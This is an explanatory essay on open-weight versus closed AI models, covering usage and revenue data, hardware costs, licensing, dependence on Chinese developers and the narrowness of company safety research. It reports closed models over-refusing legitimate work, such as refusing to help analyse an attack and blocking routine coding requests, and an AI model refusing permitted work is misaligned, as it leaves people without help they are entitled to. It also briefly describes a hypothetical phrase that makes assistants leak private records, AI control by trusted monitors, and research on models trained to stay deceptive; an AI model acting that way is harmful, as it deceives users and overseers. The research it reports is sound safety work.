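These rules can affect people who have done nothing wrong. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added a classifier that it said blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported. It also warned that some routine coding and debugging requests would go to Opus 4.8 until it could better tell honest requests from attempted misuse. Anthropic had already acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

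Someone who runs an open-weight model chooses which classifiers to use, can train away unwanted refusals and has no account that the developer can close. Krikorian points out that a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers, so it doesn't extend to people who aren't customers. In July, Hugging Face had to rely on an open model because closed ones refused to help it analyse an attack.

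Competition among closed-model companies gives customers some protection, since a person who dislikes one company's rules can try another's. This protection weakens as the rules become more alike. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic is developing a shared framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards. This is a sensible way to improve safety, but if all the leading companies adopt the same standards, people whose legitimate work is blocked by those standards will have only open models to use.

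Users of open models still face some rules, because commercial hosts set their own terms and licences can impose conditions. Alderson cites Kimi K2.6, whose licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. These conditions are much lighter than a closed provider's, and a user who runs the model privately can often ignore them. This freedom also helps criminals. Krikorian points out that one developer can build a nurse-advice line on an open model while another uses the same model for scam calls.

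### Adapting a model to needs the supplier ignores

Leading companies have little reason to serve people who can't pay much or who need something unusual. If a model's weights are released, those people can fine-tune it themselves and run the result wherever they like. Some closed providers sell fine-tuning, but they decide which models customers can fine-tune and can withdraw the customised versions.

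Mozilla gives several examples of people building their own models. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone. A cloud service wouldn't work there because the fields often have no signal. Researchers in Lausanne worked with the Red Cross on a medical model tuned to its humanitarian guidelines and are preparing clinical trials in Switzerland and Tanzania, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Mozilla chose these examples to support its argument, so they show what people can do with open models but not how often they do it.

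Being able to adapt a model can also help when many applications share its faults. Suppose a hundred companies build customer-service assistants on the same closed model, and someone finds a phrase that makes the model reveal private records. The phrase will probably work on most of the assistants. Each company can put a filter in front of the model, but only the supplier can retrain it. If the assistants used an open-weight model instead, each company could train out the fault once it learned of it. Some might already have changed the model enough that the phrase failed, so an attacker would have to test each assistant separately.

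The closed supplier also has an advantage here, because its repair reaches all hundred companies at once. An open developer can publish a corrected version, but each company has to install it and some never will. Light fine-tuning leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged, so many faults survive, and it can accidentally weaken the safety training. On balance, adaptation probably leads to fewer failures that hit every company at once and more small ones that go unnoticed.

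Using different base models would reduce shared faults more reliably, and open weights give people more base models to choose from. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter were open-weight, although developers in China had built seven of those eight.

### A third of the use, 4% of the revenue

Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Krikorian describes this as a third of "the world's AI work", which overstates it. The estimate of use comes from OpenRouter, and Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) notes that it leaves out services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. According to MIT Sloan, OpenRouter handles only about 1% of worldwide spending on running models, and Nagle says there that it attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models.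 The estimate also leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own machines, which makes the share of open models look smaller.

The two figures in Mozilla's claim may also come from different periods. The Open Source Initiative cites the same report as giving open models 20% of use and 4% of revenue. Those figures fit Nagle and Yue's data from 2025, when closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's use and 96% of its revenue, at six times the average price of open ones. If open models have 4% of revenue, closed models would earn six times as much per token if open models had 20% of use, and twelve times as much if they had a third. The 4% revenue figure therefore probably belongs with the 20% use figure.

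Vercel, which hosts web applications, also passes its customers' requests to AI models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June 2026 open models accounted for 29% of Vercel's tokens but less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's models accounted for 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending.

Open models' share of use has grown quickly. @IT reports that they accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by mid-2026. Tunguz, an investor, puts their share at 69.1% in a June count that covers only models he could classify. Token counts give more weight to cheap models that do a lot of bulk work, but in August DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests, where Google had led for 51 weeks.

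Large companies still mostly use models from three leading companies. In mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, or 77% between them. By the end of the year the three had about 88% of enterprise use through APIs, the connections that let a company's software call a model, according to Menlo Ventures (2025). Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and the two surveys may not be fully comparable, but the leading companies' share seems to have grown during a year in which open models were close behind theirs. One reason may be that fewer developers get open models into production. In Mozilla's survey, 51% of developers using open models had done so, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes this more to poor tools and a lack of trust than to the quality of the models.

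### Is usage without revenue power?

Critics can reasonably object that handling a lot of cheap work gives nobody much power. Revenue pays for the staff and chips needed to build the next generation of models, so the companies that collect it decide what those models will look like. Someone who downloads an open model saves money but gains no say in what any developer builds next.

Open models can limit what the leading companies charge without earning much themselves, just as a cheap generic drug limits the price of a patented rival. When many hosts sell the same model, its price falls close to cost and customers keep the difference. We should therefore expect open models to earn little revenue if they are holding prices down.

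But a threat to leave only works if customers would actually leave. Nagle and Yue found that many people used closed models that cost more and scored worse on benchmarks than an available open model. In the earlier example, the quality gap would then be worth zero or less, so a customer who still paid $6 when the open model cost $1 must have valued the cost of switching at $5 or more, rather than $1. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving such customers to better open models would have saved them about $24.8 billion in 2025. The customers may have trusted the brand, wanted to avoid foreign models or cared about qualities that benchmarks don't measure, and Nagle and Yue don't claim that they were irrational.

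Some large customers have responded to high bills by limiting their use of AI coding tools. According to @IT, one Microsoft division used up its annual AI budget in months and cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, then capped each employee at $1,500 a month per tool. But @IT doesn't report that either of them moved to an open model, and customers can put pressure on a seller by using less of its closed product whether or not an open model exists.

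The ceiling therefore seems to work best for developers with a lot of routine work and the skill to move it, and much less well for large companies that value contracts and support. Even for those developers, it depends on someone continuing to fund new open models. A company that earns little from publishing weights will be tempted to charge for commercial use. Mistral Medium 3.5 already has a licence with an exception based on revenue, and Alderson says Alibaba has released some models first, or only, through its own service. If such terms stop independent hosts from selling a model, the company that made it no longer has to match their prices and can set the hosting cost in the example itself.

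## What stays concentrated even when weights are open?

A company that publishes a model's weights still has the chips, data, staff and money that produced them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in the Wisconsin Law Review, describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, that different groups control. They think the usual choice between "open" and "closed" hides this. Whoever owns the lower layers, such as computing power, can still influence who runs an open model, what it costs to run and whether anyone trains a better one.

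### Running a model the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896. This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, because the chips have to hold all 896 experts in case the model chooses them for the next token.

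Moonshot stored most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, all the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, but some parts need more precision, so the published file takes up 1.56 terabytes. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the AI chip rental company Spheron, compares that figure with the Nvidia machines on the market. The prices are Spheron's for 12 November 2026.

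| Machine | Total memory | Does K3 fit? | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 chips | 1,536 GB | No, about 25 GB short | – |
| 8 B300 chips | 2,304 GB | Yes | $53.92 |
| 16 B200 chips | 3,072 GB | Yes | $83.52 |
| 32 H100 chips (an older type) | 2,560 GB | Yes, but slowly | $70.40 |

These are "spot" prices, for capacity that the owner can take back without notice. The guide's hardware limits seem sound. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models, also reports that K3 barely fits on one eight-chip B300 machine. On 32 H100s, one test produced only 5.8 tokens a second for a single user, about as fast as a person reads.

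The cheapest machine that runs K3 well therefore costs about $470,000 a year to rent. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a production service, which would cost about $3.8 million a year at the same price per chip.

Whether renting a machine is worthwhile depends on how busy it is. Spheron tested K3.1 Pro, K3's successor of the same size, on the eight-chip B300 machine. With 64 requests at once, it produced 2,073 tokens a second, at a cost of $6.65 per million. Moonshot charges $15 per million for K3, so a company would have to keep its machine at roughly half capacity, day and night, before renting became cheaper than paying Moonshot. (Moonshot also charges for the text a customer sends, which slightly lowers this threshold.) A hospital or a small software firm could rarely do this, so it would normally pay a host that serves many customers at once.

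The customer can still change hosts, but every host needs the same kind of chip, which very few companies design. vLLM can run K3 on eight of AMD's MI355X chips as well as on Nvidia's, so Nvidia isn't the only possible supplier.

Running these models also takes skill. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes getting K3 to work on 16 Nvidia H200 chips with a different program after vLLM failed with a memory bug. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied posts from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members liked the privacy and control, but a steep learning curve and confusing, only partly compatible software put people off.

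Skill spreads more easily than hardware. Moonshot published fast code for K3's unusual internal design, and an outside programmer, Shikhar Mishra, then made it faster on H100s. Within a day, vLLM's team had tested his improvements and begun adding them to vLLM. The team also published a small helper model that predicts K3's next few tokens for K3 to check. On 16 chips, this raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second.

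### Training the next model

Training a successor to K3 requires far more computing power than running K3. The US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open weights in 2024. Its chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research* notes that Meta expected to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of that year, at a cost of more than $7 billion, while leading universities had hundreds. A university with a few hundred H100s could run several copies of K3 but couldn't train a comparable model.

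Most open developers also don't release their training data, and they may have disclosed less about it over time, partly to protect what makes their models valuable. A closed company can learn from its customers' conversations, but an open developer usually doesn't see how people use its model. NTIA points out that open models therefore improve less from use. Users benefit from keeping their records private, but the leading companies are left with a source of data that nobody else has.

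Governments can also slow open developers by restricting their access to chips. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on data centres in Asian countries outside China that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed its GLM releases as a result. The article suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models, which Mozilla put at three to six months in September, could grow to nine months, partly because American companies have made it harder to distil their models.

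The nine-month figure is a guess about the future, but the gap is already large. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, which would replace some of its dependence on Nvidia with dependence on Huawei.

### Does openness help the companies underneath?

Some critics argue that open models can even strengthen the companies that own the other layers. In the 2024 Nature paper *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argue that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI. They also think powerful companies make vague claims about openness to influence policy.

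An earlier version, *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023), explains how a company can gain by giving away a model or a tool. Outside programmers build on it, the company's way of doing things becomes the standard, and the company can use the outsiders' improvements in its own products without paying for them. Rivals who sell something similar lose customers. Alex Engler, whom NTIA cites, similarly argued that Google and Meta may have strengthened their positions by publishing TensorFlow and PyTorch, their free tools for building AI.

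Cloud companies can gain more directly, because people who use a free model still have to pay for computing power. When Microsoft began offering Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, reporters asked why it would support a rival to its partner OpenAI. A spokesperson replied that a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the go-to cloud platform for AI work.

NTIA was less critical of openness but concluded that open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because few organisations have the computing power to compete there. It was more optimistic about competition among products built on the models. It also warned that open weights could make the industry look more competitive than it is. There might be hundreds of applications and dozens of model names while a few companies still controlled most of the chips and skilled staff.

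Two years later, NTIA seems to have been mostly right about the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google increased their share of the enterprise market in 2025, and open models earn only a few per cent of revenue. DeepSeek and Moonshot have come much closer to the frontier than readers of the 2024 report might have expected, but they used large budgets and many chips of their own. Share prices after K3's launch suggest that open weights have changed competition just below the frontier more than competition at it.

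The evidence for Widder and colleagues' argument is more mixed. Civil liberties groups warned NTIA in 2024 that a large developer might benefit from outsiders' work on its open models and then stop publishing them, knowing that smaller rivals couldn't replace it. Meta did something like this when it launched Muse Spark as a closed service. But Llama never gave Meta a dominant position, and many developers moved to Chinese models. Nvidia fits the argument better because it can sell chips whichever model people choose.

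People would need chips and data centres even if every model were closed, and the leading companies would probably still buy many of their chips from Nvidia. So it's easy to show that chips and data centres stay concentrated when weights are open, but much harder to show that open weights make them more concentrated than they would otherwise be.

### Who makes the models people download?

A few organizations could also dominate open models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The team, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs.

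Raw download counts are misleading because software often fetches old models automatically. vLLM, for example, downloads a small Meta model whenever it runs its tests. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models account for 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total. For most comparisons they counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, since later ones are more likely to be automatic. They also paid trained annotators to record details such as training data and architecture for 2,875 of the most popular models.

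They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists use to study markets. It squares each developer's share of downloads and adds up the results. If ten developers each have 10%, the HHI is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one has 70% and three have 10% each, it is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. They also used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same share and close to 1 when one developer has nearly everything. The HHI is most sensitive to the largest developers, while the Gini coefficient reflects inequality across all developers.

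Downloads were most concentrated before late 2022. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of them, and the top 100 developers had more than 90%. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, then led thousands of people to publish their own adapted versions. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14% of the latest year's downloads.

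The ranking of countries also changed. The table shows each group's share of downloads, both over the whole period and for models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

| Origin of the model's publisher | Whole period | Models from the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| International or online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| Individuals with no affiliation | 38.7% | 33.8% |

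Companies accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Much of this apparent spread comes from repackaging. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models to run on smaller machines had more than 22% of the latest year's downloads. If a volunteer shrinks a DeepSeek model to fit on a laptop, downloads of that version are counted as the volunteer's. When Longpre and colleagues also counted downloads by the developer of the original model, Google, Meta and OpenAI still lost their dominance, so repackaging doesn't explain the whole shift.

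The annotators also found that training data became less open. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022, but only about 40% in 2025. Part of the drop comes from the move from older language tools to chatbots, whose developers have more to lose by revealing their data.

Download counts are a rough measure of use and an even less reliable measure of power. A host that downloads K3 once and serves a million customers counts the same as a student who downloads it out of curiosity, and the host's customers aren't counted at all. The median downloaded model in 2025 had only 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as K3. The mean was 20.8 billion, because a few well-equipped users downloaded very large models. We can therefore learn a lot from the study about hobbyists and developers who need a small tool, but little about who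 supplies the models that might compete with Claude or GPT.

Longpre and colleagues' figures end in August 2025, and the researchers say the figures are best for broad trends. China's lead seems to have grown since then, judging by OpenRouter's traffic in August 2026. Longpre and colleagues distrust OpenRouter because its range of users and models is limited, but both measures show Chinese developers ahead of American ones.

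### Why companies publish expensive models, and why they stop

Nathan Lambert doubts that companies will keep giving away models near the frontier. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that companies can afford to publish a model when it helps them sell something else. Nvidia publishes models to support its chip business. Google and OpenAI can charge for their best models while publishing small ones that customers adapt for particular jobs. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, publishing was also a way for Chinese companies to catch up with American rivals.

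These reasons weaken as a model gets better. A company with one of the best models could earn a lot by selling access to it, and it has to recover training costs, which Lambert says are rising from millions of dollars to billions. He expects more companies to publish small models and fewer to publish near-frontier ones. He thinks Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai will come under pressure first, because they are startups and may struggle to pay for larger training runs.

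Nvidia is in the best position to continue releasing open models, but Lambert gives several reasons why it might stop. Its models might become good enough to compete with its largest customers. Those customers might start making their own chips, which would reduce the profits that pay for the models. Or Nvidia might decide its chips are worth more if it uses them to build a closed model. Lambert proposes a consortium whose members share the cost of training.

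There are already signs of the retreat he predicts. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Dina (2026) reports in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese developers may start charging cloud companies to host their models.

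On the other hand, Meta has returned to open release, Amazon has joined in and Moonshot has followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, so the number of companies publishing models isn't falling. But Amazon's Ergo scores well below K3.1 Pro, and these newcomers don't yet replace the strongest Chinese developers. Lambert's broader prediction that releases will become more common but less often near the frontier still seems plausible.

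### Tighter licences

A company can also publish its weights but restrict who may sell access to them. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name, but Willison notes that K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Interconnected puts the threshold at $20 million in annual revenue and calls it "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

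Moonshot can now demand a share of a host's revenue or refuse to make a deal, which threatens the competition among hosts that keeps open models cheap. A company that runs the model for its own staff doesn't face this restriction, but few companies can use the full capacity of a machine that costs $470,000 a year.

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review (Laurent, 2026, *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*). According to an Italian analysis, *GLM-5.3*, the threshold is $10 billion, so the licence works much like the MIT licence for a typical business. The analysis also says that Z.ai decides what the review covers. Reviewing companies that serve millions of people could prevent some misuse, especially since GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, but it also lets Z.ai turn away the hosts with the most computing power. DeepSeek has made its licences more permissive,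 which is one reason Alderson calls the move towards stricter terms a general trend rather than a universal one.

### Reliance on China

Most of the companies behind the strongest open models are Chinese, so a single government could interrupt much of the supply. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Those models would do the most to limit the power of the leading American companies.

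DeepSeek has also said it may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, unless its own analysis shows a margin of safety. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the future of open release depend partly on one company's private judgement.

Beijing doesn't seem to have decided what it wants for open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and security and control in the same speech in July. Chinese officials have long insisted on having both, even when they conflict. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models now but wants to show that it could. Limits on a few of the most capable models seem more likely than a ban on all open models, since China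 gains influence when foreign companies build on its technology.

### A few rivals or none

Having even a few companies publish strong models is much better than having none. A customer needs only one model that is good enough, and the companies that publish them are rivals, so if one stops, its users can move to another. After Meta closed its flagship, developers could turn to Chinese models, and people who wanted Alibaba's latest Qwen could use K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 instead.

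This reply works well when one company changes its mind, but less well when something affects many companies at once. A strict Chinese export rule could stop new releases from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. People would keep their copies of K3.1 Pro, but it is 18 points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and would fall further behind as new closed models came out. Mistral and the American developers would still publish models, but Ergo's score suggests how much weaker those alternatives might be.

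Counting the companies that publish open models therefore makes the supply look safer than it is. Another strong Chinese model would help if Moonshot ran out of money, but would do little to protect against a decision by the Chinese government. A slightly weaker model from Europe, India or the United States would probably add more security, especially if its developer could train the next one without the same chips.

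## Is safety research at the leading AI companies too narrow?

The leading companies have more chips, staff and money than anyone else, so they largely determine which safety problems are studied on the most capable models. Most of the safety research they publish covers a few topics, mainly training models on human feedback and working out what happens inside them. But research elsewhere is also concentrated in a few topics, and there is much less evidence about why the companies choose the topics they do or whether their choices make AI less safe.

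### Why a company's agenda might narrow

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three commercial reasons for a company to work on a safety problem. The work can improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

Usefulness in products is probably the strongest reason companies favor some kinds of safety research over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots much better at doing what users ask. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, might one day help people supervise systems that know more than they do. But it is much further from use in products, so companies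 have less reason to pay for it.

Commercial incentives can also discourage safety research. For example, some researchers train a small model to deceive people, then test whether standard safety methods remove the deception. These models are called "model organisms" because researchers use them much as biologists use mice. Delaney and colleagues point out that such work does little for customers and could produce alarming headlines. A court might also be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had revealed a danger.

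AI companies want good safety tests because regulators increasingly ask for results, but a company that designs its own tests may be tempted to make them too easy to pass.

Companies also tend to study their own models and users, because they have data on them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, which covered people who used the Claude app but not businesses that built products on the model. Usage records can also reveal bias or manipulation, which a company facing lawsuits has little reason to publicise.

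Safety researchers need chips that their company could use for other things. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among building better models, safety research and serving customers, so any extra chips for safety have to come from one of the other two. Gan assumes that safety gets 5% of the chips. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning AI far more capable than people. By September 2024 it had disbanded the team responsible. Researchers who have to compete for chips will probably favour projects that also improve the next model.

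Companies can also keep results to themselves. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and cited reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Microsoft and several universities, so secrecy can't explain the whole drop. Withholding results keeps outsiders from challenging them, and Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge one another's assumptions.

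Finally, the companies may hire people who think alike. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) distinguishes a "monoculture of knowers", whose members share a standpoint, from a "monoculture of knowing", whose members share methods. A company that recruited from every country could still have a monoculture of knowing if everyone it hired measured safety with the same benchmarks.

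### How much variety is worth

As a made-up example, suppose ten teams are working on the same safety problem, such as detecting when a model is lying, and each team's approach has a 10% chance of working. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten teams use the same approach, they succeed or fail together, so the chance is only 10%.

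| What the ten teams do | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Ten independent approaches | 65% |
| Two independent approaches, with five teams on each | 19% |
| One approach, copied ten times | 10% |

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) cites a related theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which shows that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones, but not that it usually does.

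The calculation assumes that every approach is equally promising. If one approach had a 50% chance of success and the other nine had 1% each, trying all ten would give a 54% chance that at least one succeeds, only four percentage points more than trying the best one alone. Variety therefore helps most when nobody knows which approach is best, which is often the case in a new field.

It also assumes that extra teams add nothing to an approach, when in practice they share tools and catch each other's mistakes. But to match ten separate attempts, they would have to raise the approach's chance of success from 10% to 65%, which is a lot to expect from extra staff. Concentration makes more sense when the work needs a minimum scale. If a small team without enough chips has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten such teams succeeds is just under 10%, and one large project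 could easily do better.

A successful approach also has to reach the people who build the models. Safety may require several methods used together rather than one breakthrough.

Narrow safety research at the companies may be harmless specialisation if universities and governments cover the topics the companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that outside funders place different "bets" from the companies. The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, has put £59 million into AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, a topic on which the companies have published very little.

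### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in the single category that fitted best.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 | 24% |
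| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five other topics, including honesty and model organisms | 11 | 14% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

The last topic, usually called AI control, is about preventing a model from doing damage even if it tries to. One method is to have a weaker, trusted model check the stronger model's code for hidden flaws. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. They were more pessimistic about companies doing more work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems and fundamentally different ways of building AI, because they saw little commercial reason for it.

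Strauss and colleagues studied a larger sample and compared companies with universities. They identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. They used a language model to sort the papers into eight categories and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Company research increasingly concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend. Research on bias came mostly from the universities.

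The team also searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to high-risk uses and harms. These areas accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

The difference between 4% and 6% is small, but the differences on some topics are proportionally larger. Misinformation was the subject of about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers, and the figures for medicine were similar. Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, however, were the subject of 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers. We would expect this if companies gave priority to faults that annoy paying customers, although the 1.6% represents only 24 papers.

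Strauss and colleagues disagree with Delaney and colleagues about which research is missing. Delaney's team is concerned with large-scale accidents and misuse, so it points to the lack of work on AI systems that deceive people or collude with one another. Strauss's team thinks companies already focus too much on such speculative dangers and too little on harm from products people use now. Both teams find that company research clusters around training and testing models, so the clustering is probably real. Whether it makes the research too narrow depends on which harms matter most.

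### What publication counts leave out

Counts of papers leave out work that companies don't publish. Delaney and colleagues think research on robustness is especially likely to stay private, because explaining a defence can help attackers get round it. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering what models produce, but companies do a lot of this work. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Claude Fable 5 would appear in such a count only if the company published a paper about it.

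Delaney and colleagues could also easily miss joint research, because they included a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. According to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about 80% of papers written jointly by companies and universities have an academic first author. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that they missed relevant DeepMind work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems, so their count of zero papers on interactions between AI systems is too low.

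Even identifying company papers can be hard. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 and couldn't confidently classify the authors' institutions for 37% of them. Manual checks suggested most of these came from universities or joint teams.

Sorting research into categories can make it look more or less varied than it is. Delaney and colleagues' human feedback category includes debate, training on feedback from other AI systems and several other techniques that could succeed or fail separately. But papers in different categories may all rely on the same assumption, for example that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

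### The case for the companies

The companies have the most capable models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in those models. They also have records of how millions of people use their models. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, safety accounted for 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't neglecting safety for other research. Other researchers also use the companies' work heavily. The average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper.

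The leading companies' research is more varied than one would expect from their incentives alone. DeepMind has a team working on game theory and interactions between AI systems, and senior figures at DeepMind and Anthropic sit on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that funds similar work. Researchers at Anthropic pioneered model organisms, even though Delaney and colleagues found little commercial reason to pursue them.

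Companies also publish findings that make their products look bad. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic researchers showed that models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Anthropic has reported that criminals have used Claude for recruitment fraud and malware. DeepMind researchers have tested their own models for persuasion and deception. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results.

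These are good reasons not to assume that companies publish only what suits them. But outsiders can't tell how many unwelcome findings companies have withheld. Tests by a rival are more independent than a company's own, although the rival may share many of its methods and assumptions.

### Is research elsewhere more varied?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives a more recent count, though it doesn't separate companies from other institutions. Language models classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identified 2,182 that were mainly about the safety of highly capable AI. Their share of all papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: understanding models' internal workings, attacking models to find weaknesses and training them to behave well. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were about control,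 deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

The three largest categories in Delaney and colleagues' sample made up 75% of the companies' papers. The similar percentages in the two studies make it harder to argue that companies are unusually narrow, but they don't prove that companies and the wider field are equally narrow, because the studies cover different years and use different categories.

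Academics have their own reasons to concentrate on the same topics. Delaney and colleagues note that studying models' internal workings suits universities because it doesn't require the largest models and the results are easy to turn into papers. Researchers may also follow the companies' lead because company papers attract many citations. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, while 1.1% included studies of people and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems.

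People outside the companies may also share funders and assumptions. Silva cites Ahmed and colleagues, who describe the safety community as a group with overlapping funding networks and a shared concern about catastrophic risk. Strauss and colleagues argue that this outlook spread from companies to research centres at universities such as Berkeley and Stanford. Researchers also move between universities and companies, so a university team may be less independent than it appears.

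The research is more varied if we include AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Silva found 4,226 ethics papers, nearly twice as many as safety papers, and the ethics papers were about ten times as likely to include studies of people. But the two fields have limited contact. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Researchers' interests overlap more than their collaborations do, since about half of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

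Separating safety from ethics can hide problems with safety methods. Silva cites papers showing that toxic-language filters, and training meant to make models less toxic, can harm speakers of African American English. These findings are clearly relevant to safety, but the papers present them as ethics. Silva normally classifies work on social bias as ethics, which partly explains why so few safety papers mention race, but the papers' own wording shows the same divide.

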